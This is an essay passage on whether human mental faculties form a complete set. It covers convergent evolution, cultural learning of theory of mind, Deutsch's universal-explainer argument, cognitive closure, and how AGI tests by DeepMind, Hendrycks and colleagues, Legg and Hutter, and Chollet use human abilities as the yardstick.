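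This is good evidence that some human faculties are less accidental than they look. It could mean that any capable mind needs them, or only that these animals faced similar problems. *Time in mind* favours the second explanation, and its examples of such problems include finding food that varies with place and season and keeping track of complicated social relationships. An animal that hides food benefits from remembering where it put it, but a mind that never had to eat might not need the same kind of memory.

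Crows and apes also inherited neurons, basic forms of learning and a hippocampus from their common ancestor. The chickadee needs its hippocampus to find seeds, much as Henry Molaison needed his to remember new events. Part of the resemblance between crows and apes therefore comes from shared ancestry, so the cuttlefish, which is more distantly related to apes, is more informative than the crows.

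Convergent evolution has also produced at least one ability that humans lack, the electric sense, which evolved separately in African and South American river fish. If repeated evolution were enough to show that every mind needs a faculty, then human minds would lack one they need. The best-known examples of convergence are human-like partly because psychologists usually test animals for things humans do.

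Human intelligence as a whole appears to have evolved only once. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* contrasts its late and single appearance with the ape-like abilities that evolved independently in elephants, whales and some birds. The component abilities seem fairly common, but one case of the full combination is too few to tell whether it was a lucky accident or would have evolved again in another lineage.

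### Faculties that people learn from one another

The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that some of the most distinctive human faculties do not come from genes, contrary to what the argument has assumed so far. *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2018) argues that cultural evolution shaped imitation, language and theory of mind, which she calls mindreading. Children still inherit what *The cultural evolution of teaching* calls a "genetic starter kit", which includes greater tolerance of other people, more attention to them, and better general abilities for learning and self-control. Children use these to build more specialised abilities from what they pick up around them. A new way of thinking can then spread from person to person, or die out, without any genetic change.

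Literacy is the clearest example, since nobody learns to read without contact with writing. In a 2014 paper, Heyes and Chris Frith compared theory of mind to literacy, proposing that adults teach children about thoughts and wishes much as they teach them to read. Strickland and Jacob dispute that paper in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*.

The usual test of this ability involves two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally's belief is false will say that Sally will look for it in the basket. Children usually begin to pass at about four.

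Some of the best evidence for cultural learning comes from Nicaragua. Until the late 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had no common sign language. Then a special school in Managua expanded, and its deaf pupils began to create one. *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009) tested adults who had learned the early, limited version as children. They used few signs for thoughts or beliefs and, despite decades of dealing with other people, failed a false-belief test that required very little language. Signers whose language developed over the next two years also got better at the test.

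In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four deaf adults who had no full language and used home-made gestures with their families. They could tell what a person sitting opposite them saw, and how an object looked from the other side. They could also remember what a photograph showed after the scene had changed. But they failed the false-belief tests. Spanish speakers who could hear but had almost no schooling did better, though some of them also failed. This suggests that language matters more than schooling. The result needs some caution because the main group had only four people.

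These studies show that theory of mind needs language, or something that comes with it, to develop fully, but not that culture built it. A kitten raised in the dark does not develop normal vision, even though cats don't learn to see from other cats. Nicaragua also provides evidence that some faculties are inborn. The children there invented a language with no existing one to copy, which linguists such as Steven Pinker have cited as a sign that humans have an inborn capacity for language.

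*Nativists*, who think theory of mind is largely inborn, have another reply. *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) explains their view that young children understand beliefs but fail the test because it makes heavy demands on attention and self-control. Researchers can avoid some of these demands by recording where a child looks. The Transmitter notes that in the first such study, toddlers looked towards the correct place even while giving the wrong answer aloud. It also notes that nobody had tried such a test on the deaf Nicaraguan adults, who might well have passed.

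The infant evidence has weakened since then. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) ran a large study across many laboratories to test whether people look in different places depending on whether someone else knows a fact, which is a simpler distinction than the one between true and false belief. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers did not show the predicted difference. The team included Renée Baillargeon, whose laboratory had produced one of the best-known results supporting the nativists.

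The toddlers may still have understood more than their gaze showed. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe several large infant studies that found no effect or even the opposite effect, and warn that it is hard to tell whether the original ideas or the methods were wrong. The same baby may respond differently from one session to the next. So the nativist reply has lost much of its support, but nobody has shown that it is wrong.

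If Heyes is right that people learn theory of mind much as they learn to read, it is hard to count theory of mind as a human faculty while excluding reading because it is learned. If both count, the human repertoire has grown within recorded history, with no genetic change to explain it. If neither counts, then theory of mind, one of the abilities people most often look for in AI, is not a basic faculty.

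Critics of the human endpoint could point out that anyone who listed human faculties before the invention of writing would have left out literacy. Defenders could answer that people added literacy with the brains they already had and might be able to add other faculties, though that depends on which existing abilities of the brain those faculties could build on.

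## Can humans already think anything that can be thought?

Some defenders of the human endpoint think people could add any way of thinking they lack. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, calls humans *universal explainers*, meaning that they can come to understand anything that any other mind could. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that a brain can run any program, so its only limits are speed and memory, and people can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, the same technology could speed up human thought. Deutsch also considers whether another mind might have special hardware for, say, mathematical insight. He argues that such hardware could only be another computer exchanging signals with the rest of the brain, and that an artificial device producing the same signals would do the same job.

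Some ideas might be impossible for people to grasp, however fast they thought. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length, Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If it is anything else, he thinks Rees's claim amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". If Deutsch is right, a machine could think faster or remember more than a human, but it would never have a thought that humans could not come to understand.

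### What makes a machine universal

The claim about brains and programs goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine modelled on a person doing sums on squared paper. The machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a fixed table of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which rule to use next. To add one to a binary number, for example, the head starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

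That table can only add one. Turing proved that a single machine can do the work of any other if someone writes the other machine's table on its tape, because it can look up each rule and follow it. This is *computational universality*, the ability to carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory. An ordinary laptop has it, apart from its limited memory, and so does a person with enough paper, who can also follow a table of rules.

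Once a computer is universal, making it faster lets it finish sooner but doesn't expand what it can eventually compute. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis suggest in *The end of science?* (2020) that animal minds may be like adding machines, which have fixed limits, while human thought is more like a universal computer.

No Turing machine can solve certain well-defined problems, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Deutsch's argument also assumes that a computer could simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) disputes that assumption and concludes that AGI is impossible. If it is right, people have abilities that no computer could ever have, but this would not rule out other living minds with still more.

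### LeCun, Hassabis and chess

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed publicly in December 2025 about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, who was leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to humans. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but he described human brains and the largest AI models as "approximate Turing Machines", whose design would let them learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

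LeCun's main example was chess. He thinks people are bad at it because they cannot store and search a large enough tree of moves. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

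Chess is weak evidence against Hassabis, because LeCun attributes human weakness at the game to limited memory and speed, which Hassabis and Deutsch already allow for. Moravec's paradox is better evidence that the human mind is specialised. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that computers could do well at chess and reasoning tests but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. If the human mind were equally suited to every task, the tasks that need the most computation should feel the hardest. But seeing a cup and picking it up feels effortless even though it takes a lot of computation, probably because sight and movement have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years.

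A mind can be specialised and universal at the same time. Many computers have a chip that handles graphics quickly, and they can still run any other program more slowly. Similarly, people may have fast circuits for seeing and a slow, general way of doing everything else.

### LeCun's sum

LeCun also replied to Hassabis with a calculation. Suppose that each fibre in the optic nerve is either on or off. Three fibres can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. A yes-or-no function, such as "is this a cat?", assigns an answer to every pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible functions. One eye has about a million fibres. They can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, which allow 2^(2^1,000,000) functions.

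LeCun then estimated how many of these functions a brain could represent. It has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. At 32 bits each, they hold 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so the brain has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different settings. That exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of possible functions has 301,030. A brain could therefore represent only a vanishingly small share of them.

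The arithmetic is right, but it applies just as much to machines. By LeCun's figures, a brain has enough settings to cover every function of 51 fibres, but not of 52. A computer with a million times as much memory could cover 71, and one that stored a bit in every atom of the observable universe could cover about 265. The calculation shows that every physical mind is specialised, but not that a machine would be meaningfully less specialised than a brain when the input has a million fibres.

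Nearly all of the functions are also useless. A typical one is like a list made by tossing a coin for every possible image and writing down the results. It has no pattern to learn, and the only way to compute it is to look up the answer in the list, so a mind that misses such functions is not missing any ideas. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard bound on how rare patterns are. At most one in 512 strings of a given length has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string, because there are not enough short descriptions for all of them.

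LeCun's case is stronger when he describes real patterns that people are badly equipped to notice. In an earlier interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he imagined cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random order. The child would never see as well as other people, because the visual cortex mostly connects points that are close together in the image. But the information would all still be there, and a computer could recover much of the original order by checking which fibres tend to be active together, since neighbouring points in a scene usually look alike. LeCun also suggested that the motion of heat, which physicists treat as random, might have a strong structure that humans are not wired to perceive.

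Deutsch could reply that people would write the program that unscrambles the image, and so would eventually find the pattern. This seems right for the optic nerve. But someone had to suspect that the image had an order to recover, and nobody has a comparable reason to look for structure in heat.

### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem* supports a similar point about learning. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with a hidden rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to predict what 0 gives. Most people would say 0. But 19^16 rules, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations, and only one in 19 of them gives 0. Just as many give 9. One of those gives the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)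 is divided by 19.

If every rule is equally likely, the three observations give no information about the fourth case, and no method of learning does better than guessing. David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996. Averaged over all possible problems with yes-or-no answers, every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that truly general intelligence isn't feasible, and that machines should specialise too.

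*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that the theorem assumes all problems are equally likely. Nearly all of those problems are patternless, as in LeCun's sum, but the ones people care about have patterns. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks designed for images on data about subjects such as airline delays, rearranged to look like pictures. The networks still fitted the correct answers more readily than random ones. Their preference for simple patterns was useful well outside the field they were built for, so a single learner can be good at a very wide range of real problems.

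Evolution also needs such a preference. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each follow a fixed rule. Each day they are given a number, and they survive only if they answer with the same number. If the original population contained every rule equally often, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive days with 4, 8 and 11 will survive a new number on the fourth day. Real evolution did not start from such a population, because chemistry produces simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones. A preference for simple patterns may therefore come less from accidents of primate history than from features of the world that any successful learner would have to match.

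Minds can still differ in which patterns they favor, because how simple a pattern is depends on the language used to describe it. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an ideal learner that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones, though no computer can run it exactly. Its predictions can be worse than a computable rival's only by a limited amount, which grows with the length of the program it needs to describe that rival. Two such learners using different languages would eventually agree, though one might need much more evidence.

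### Abilities that people have only in principle

Universality assumes unlimited time. Suppose a task takes 10^25 operations, roughly what it took to train a leading language model in 2023. A person working by hand at one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 3 × 10^17 years, more than 20 million times the age of the universe. If all eight billion people shared the work, they would need about 40 million years. At one mistake per million operations, they would make 10^19 mistakes. A computer that performs 10^18 operations a second would finish in under four months.

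In everyday speech, nobody would say that a person *can* do this. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same objection to Hassabis: even if brains are approximately Turing machines, limits on time, memory and attention mean they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Defenders of completeness can accept this and still argue that the difference is one of degree, because a machine that does more arithmetic than humanity could is still doing arithmetic.

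The trouble with the defence is that universality is common. A cheap programmable calculator is universal too, apart from its limited memory, but it doesn't understand quantum theory. Deutsch thinks that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could transfer one into it. In his view, then, apes lack the right software, and Turing's proof does not show that human software can explain everything.

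Deutsch's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked him whether adults who scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey could learn to explain quantum computing. Over a fifth of American adults scored at that level, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said yes, except for people with serious brain damage. He thought the rest were held back by culture and interest, like a friend of his who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel replied that identical twins who grow up apart still have similar IQ scores, and Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding to some trait that nobody has measured. He could be right, but if every failure to learn is attributed to culture or interest, no failure can count as evidence against the theory.

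### Following steps without understanding them

Someone who did all the arithmetic in a language model by hand might, after many lifetimes, produce a good answer to a question in Chinese without knowing any Chinese. The philosopher John Searle described a similar case, the *Chinese room*, in 1980. A person in a room follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, and the replies convince people outside that they are writing to a Chinese speaker. The *DIC/ISC/CRIA Seminar in Cognitive Informatics* asks whether running a program would amount to understanding if the program could sustain such exchanges for a lifetime, on any subject.

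Searle argued that a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols doesn't understand Chinese, and he used this case against claims that computers understand. A common reply is that the whole system, including the rules, understands Chinese even though the person doesn't. Neither view supports the claim that humans can think anything that can be thought. If humans can follow some alien line of thought only as this person follows the rules, then the thought isn't theirs. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives a more familiar example. A child in kindergarten could learn every symbol move in elementary logic, but would have no idea what the moves were for and couldn't reconstruct a forgotten one.

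This doesn't refute Deutsch's view, since he doesn't equate computing with explaining, but it does separate two claims that people often conflate. Turing's work gives good reason to think that humans could carry out any computation given enough time, though it leaves open whether they could understand what they had computed.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), argued that humans cannot grasp the solution to at least one problem, that of how the mind relates to the body. He introduced the term *cognitive closure* for a mind's inability to form the concepts some truth requires. A monkey may be able to grasp things a rat cannot, and a human things a monkey cannot. McGinn also imagined a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has sensed. Such a mind could notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never think of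 atoms.

McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it. But looking inward reveals experiences without showing how they depend on the brain, and studying the brain reveals only more facts about the brain. He thinks all human concepts come from one of these two sources, and that neither can supply the concept needed to link the brain to experience.

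In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) considers it a truism of biology that human thought has limits. The genes that enable humans to grow arms also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects minds to be constrained in the same way. Rats never learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept. According to Boudry and colleagues, the philosopher Jerry Fodor went further: he thought that any mind must have some structure, and that any structure rules out some thoughts. On this view, neither humans nor machines can think everything that can be thought.

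Dennett (1991) replied in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book, that the limits of the naked brain matter little because people do much of their thinking with tools. Nobody could grasp calculus without something to write on. He also thought the monkey was a poor comparison, because monkeys cannot understand questions about electrons, whereas people do understand questions about consciousness. Dennett asked for a real example of a creature that understands a question but could never understand the answer.

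That is a fair demand to make of McGinn, whose sense-bound mind is imaginary. It is a weaker objection to the general idea of closure, since humans should expect to be no more baffled by questions closed to them than a monkey is. Dennett also asked why people who can understand infinitely many sentences could not understand the ones that solve the problem. Chomsky's later reply to Deutsch answers this too. English has infinitely many sentences and none of them is in Greek, so an infinite set of explanations may still leave some out.

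Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism also does not apply to McGinn, who insists that the explanation of consciousness is entirely natural. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, yet it is not supernatural. Deutsch can reply that the comparison fails because humans are above the threshold of universality and chimpanzees are below it. But that reply works only if understanding has a single threshold, as computing does. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he assumes this only tentatively, and admits that little is known about how such human attributes arose.

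Boudry and colleagues think that McGinn and Chomsky tend to confuse having a correct theory with finding it intuitive. Mathematicians can prove that a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, but probably none of them can picture one as they picture a cube. Similarly, quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, but there is no agreed picture of what is going on. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that humans, being adapted to slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space. The aliens would have been wrong, because humans later came to understand it with brains that had hardly changed.

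### What would settle it

Boudry and colleagues want believers in closure to show that no possible combination of tools would ever help. Nobody could show that, or that humans can understand everything, but the two views predict different results when people try to learn something very hard. If the only obstacles are speed and memory, more time, better notation and more collaborators should keep helping, even if each gain takes more effort than the last. Boudry and colleagues compare this to wading into a swamp. If closure is real, people should reach a point where further effort makes no difference, just as extra training makes no difference to the rats in the prime-number maze.

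The history of physics so far suggests that difficult subjects slow human understanding without stopping it. Boudry and colleagues report that students of quantum mechanics begin by trusting the mathematics, while experts can often sense that a result is wrong before checking it. This evidence is one-sided, though, because it comes only from theories that humans were able to invent.

Machines could supply the missing cases. Suppose that an AI system made reliable predictions using a rule short enough to print on a page, but that after decades of teaching nobody could apply the rule to a new case without working through every step. Limits on human speed and memory would not explain this failure, so it would be good evidence of closure. A rule that filled a million pages would be much weaker evidence, because Deutsch could attribute the failure to the rule's length.

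A rule that is short in a machine's own terms may be very long in human ones, which complicates even this test. Any universal computer can run another's programs through an interpreter, a program that translates between them. If the interpreter for a machine's concepts were the size of a textbook, people could learn it, much as physicists learn the mathematics of curved space. If it consisted of billions of numbers with no shorter description, humans would still be universal in Turing's sense, but this universality would not help anyone understand the machine.

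## Why do tests for AGI use human faculties as the yardstick?

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

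Evaluators can't use Deutsch's argument about universal explainers to settle a claim like this, because nobody can test what a mind could come to understand with unlimited time. They need a limited set of tasks they can give a machine now. Two detailed recent proposals take their tasks from lists of human faculties.

### DeepMind's ten percentiles

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 has ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several faculties.

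Evaluators would give a system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. For each faculty, they would calculate the percentage of these people the system beat. This would produce a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score.

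Few people are above the median on all ten faculties, so a system that was would not resemble an average person. If scores followed a bell curve and any two faculties correlated at 0.5, about the usual figure for human ability tests, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten, and about one in 100,000 would be in the top 1% on all ten.

The framework is still largely a plan, and the paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties where they thought existing tests were least adequate.

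### Ten domains at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* came out in October 2025. Its 33 authors include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop the CHC model. Taking a well-educated adult as the level an AGI has to reach, they chose ten domains based on CHC, gave each a weight of 10%, and graded two OpenAI models:

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
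|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* gave GPT-5 a score of 58% and did not explain the extra point. People grade the tasks by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals, so a one-point difference means little. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for GPT-6 Astra. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the 33 people who wrote *A Definition of AGI*, estimated a 50% chance that some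 company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028.

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because it did not keep learning after training. Models can partly make up for this by keeping a very long text in their input, but Hendrycks and colleagues call that a "capability contortion" because it is expensive and breaks down over days or weeks of work. Burnell and colleagues care less about how a system remembers. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, as long as people got the same tools, though they admit that an internet search would spoil a test of memory for facts. The two schemes could therefore disagree about whether the same machine has a good memory.

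The weights within the domains are harder to defend than the equal weights between them. In *A Definition of AGI*, planning and moving a mouse pointer quickly are each worth 1%, theory of mind is worth 2%, and the quality of a system's voice is worth 3%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable, and recommend reporting the whole profile, not just the total.

The method of averaging matters even more. In an ordinary average, GPT-5's full marks in mathematics make up for its zero in memory storage. *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* combines a range of averages, some of which give much more weight to very low scores, and gets about 24% for GPT-5 from the same domain scores.

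The way the domains are divided also affects the score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of CHC with 16 broad abilities, six of which, including smell and touch, have no domain in the AGI test. That version treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, while the AGI test counts them as two. Later versions of CHC also separate them, so the choice is defensible. But if the test combined them and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would score 61%.

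*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes CHC itself from its use in judging AI. Psychologists developed CHC with no thought of judging machines, so nobody designed it to make AI look good or bad. But people who use it to judge AI have to decide how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and what counts as passing, and they should disclose those decisions.

### Why start from humans?

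The most basic reason is that humans are, as Hendrycks and colleagues write, "the only existing example of general intelligence". Nobody has a theory of which abilities general intelligence requires, so it makes sense to start from a case that works. But we can't tell from a single example which of its parts are necessary. For example, someone who had only seen birds fly might think flight requires feathers.

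Another reason is that tests of human faculties already exist. Psychologists have spent a century refining them and know how people's scores are distributed. But they designed the tests for people, and the same test can measure a different faculty in a machine. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, the test-taker works out which shape completes a visual pattern. It is a good test of reasoning for most people because they can see the shapes without effort. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as written descriptions, which put them above most humans. With the pictures, the test was probably measuring the models' visual perception as much as their reasoning.

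The most practical reason is that people need to know what machines can do in a world built around human abilities. An employer who wants to know whether a system can take over part of a job will learn more from comparing it with people than with other animals. Burnell and colleagues add that governments cannot regulate AI well without understanding its abilities clearly. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties they list would fail at some tasks that most people can do.

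That is a good reason to test for human faculties, but the link between those faculties and performance at actual work is still mostly a hypothesis. Burnell and colleagues say researchers have yet to establish how each faculty affects performance in practice, and that developers should also test a system on the job it will do. Hendrycks and colleagues are even more cautious and say their score does not directly predict automation.

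These reasons support using human faculties as a yardstick, but none of them requires humans to have every possible mental faculty. Both groups could use their tests unchanged if machines turned out to have a dozen faculties that humans lack.

### An ability that earns nothing

Suppose two systems, Alder and Birch, each score 70% under the scheme in *A Definition of AGI*, with the same mark in every domain. Birch can also use raw readings from 10,000 sensors on a power grid to predict hours in advance which line will fail. Engineers who have worked on the grid for their whole careers can't do this, and nothing they know about memory, reasoning or perception helps them describe how Birch does it.

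Birch earns no points for this because no domain covers it. A DeepMind profile might not distinguish the two systems either, because evaluators can calculate a percentile only for tasks they thought to give people.

Now suppose the graders add an eleventh domain for Birch's ability and weight all eleven equally. Birch gets full marks in it and rises to 73% (80 out of 110), while Alder falls to 64%. A person with full marks in all ten original domains falls from 100% to 91%, and no human can score 100%. The original scheme avoids this only because its domains were chosen so that a well-educated adult can do well in them.

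Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly reply that they set out to define human-level AI, and that Birch's ability is irrelevant to whether a machine has reached that level. The total score misleads only if someone reads it as a measure of everything a system can do. But people may well read it that way, because it runs from 0% to 100% and its name refers to general intelligence.

Even for abilities on the list, improvement stops counting once a system has full marks. Khoja and Hiscott say that language models have "far superior reserves of knowledge than any human", but general knowledge is worth at most 10% of the score. A model that knew a thousand times as much as GPT-5 could score only one point higher on it. The score therefore leaves out large differences of degree as well as any differences of kind.

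### Categories broad enough to hold anything

The human list arguably covers Birch's ability already, but only through a very broad entry. Burnell and colleagues define problem solving as "the ability to find effective solutions to domain-specific problems". Predicting failures on a power grid surely counts, but it is hard to think of any useful ability that wouldn't. A list with an entry this broad will look complete whatever machines turn out to do, so its completeness tells us very little about minds.

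Very narrow categories have the opposite problem. CHC includes more than 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a complicated picture quickly. Almost any new skill will seem to be missing from a list that detailed, even a skill that people could learn in a week.

Burnell and colleagues say that AI systems already have some capabilities "not found in humans", such as perceiving by LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and generating images directly. LiDAR easily fits their broad definition of perception, and making images fits their definition of generation, but they do not use these definitions to argue that humans have every faculty.

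Neither example clearly differs in kind from what people can do. Blind people who use mouth clicks also judge distance from a reflected signal, and a painter can produce a picture, though much more slowly and by other means. Text is a more revealing case. People take in writing through their eyes or fingertips, while a language model receives it directly as chunks of characters. Burnell and colleagues class this as perception and acknowledge that it has no direct human equivalent. But they still measure it against its nearest human counterpart, since their minimum for AGI is to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

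A useful category should help people predict what a system can do. Evaluators could therefore check whether systems that are good at other kinds of problem solving are also good at predicting grid failures. If they are, calling Birch's ability to predict these failures "problem solving" is informative. But if Alder solved every other kind of problem as well as Birch and was useless at predicting grid failures, the label would still fit Birch's ability without explaining it. This check requires many systems that have the ability to different degrees, so evaluators can't learn much from it about an ability found in only one machine.

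### Measuring intelligence without humans

Shane Legg, one of the authors of the DeepMind framework, once proposed a measure that does not mention humans at all. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter defined *universal intelligence* as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is anything that responds to what the agent does and gives it rewards, such as a game that awards points. The formula is:

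Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that could run the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could run, and each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

Suppose there were only two environments, with programs 3 and 10 bits long. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that scored 0.6 in the short one and 0 in the long one would have an intelligence of 0.075. Another that scored 0.5 in the short one and a perfect 1 in the long one would have only about 0.063, because the long one has so little weight.

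The length of a program depends on the programming language, which someone has to choose. In a different language, the same two environments might take 6 and 4 bits. The first agent would then have an intelligence of about 0.009 and the second about 0.070, reversing their ranking. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an agent that is ideal under one language can score close to the minimum under another. Choosing the language amounts to choosing which tasks matter, although this choice is easy to overlook in the formula.

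Birch would gain almost nothing from this measure in any ordinary language. If the shortest program for the power grid were 1,000 bits long, the grid's weight would be about 1 divided by a 302-digit number.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject universal intelligence as a goal for AI because no finite system could perform well in every computable environment. It could still serve as a measure, since it could rank systems that score far below the maximum. The more serious problem is that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity (K) in general, so researchers can only approximate the formula. Legg and Hutter called human intelligence "far too limited" a basis for a definition, but they acknowledged that their own definition needed more work before it could become a practical test. Human tests, whatever their faults, can already be used in practice.

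### Measuring how fast a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor guide to intelligence, because a developer can build skill into a system or produce it with enough training data. He proposed measuring *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how well a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. Suppose two programs learn a new card game to the same standard, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. If they began with the same built-in knowledge, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's measure. A system also scores higher if the situations it masters differ greatly from those it practised on.

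Efficiency is always relative to a set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope, and his formula weights each task by how much people value skill at it. For his test, ARC, he chose puzzles that require only knowledge psychologists think people are born with or acquire early, such as that objects persist and can be counted. He did this because he thinks human intelligence is the right standard for comparison. A mind that started from different assumptions might learn other things quickly and still do badly on ARC.

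The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models from earlier in 2026. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7%, according to the AGI Society, and 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person.

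This is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra learns efficiently within the test, but counting actions leaves out what a system learned beforehand. The model had an enormous amount of training before its first level, and the people had decades of ordinary life. Chollet's measure is supposed to account for both, but nobody has a good common unit for them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that a system could master ARC-AGI-3 without being AGI.

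Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Chollet about the importance of learning but object to using humans as the standard. In February 2026 they proposed a different goal, *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). An SAI could learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills, because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited and they cannot all be tested.

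This is the only definition here that explicitly requires abilities that humans lack. Still, its first half covers everything humans can do, and its second half depends on what counts as useful. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the second half to useful tasks to exclude endless pointless ones. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria for usefulness, but leave the choice to others.

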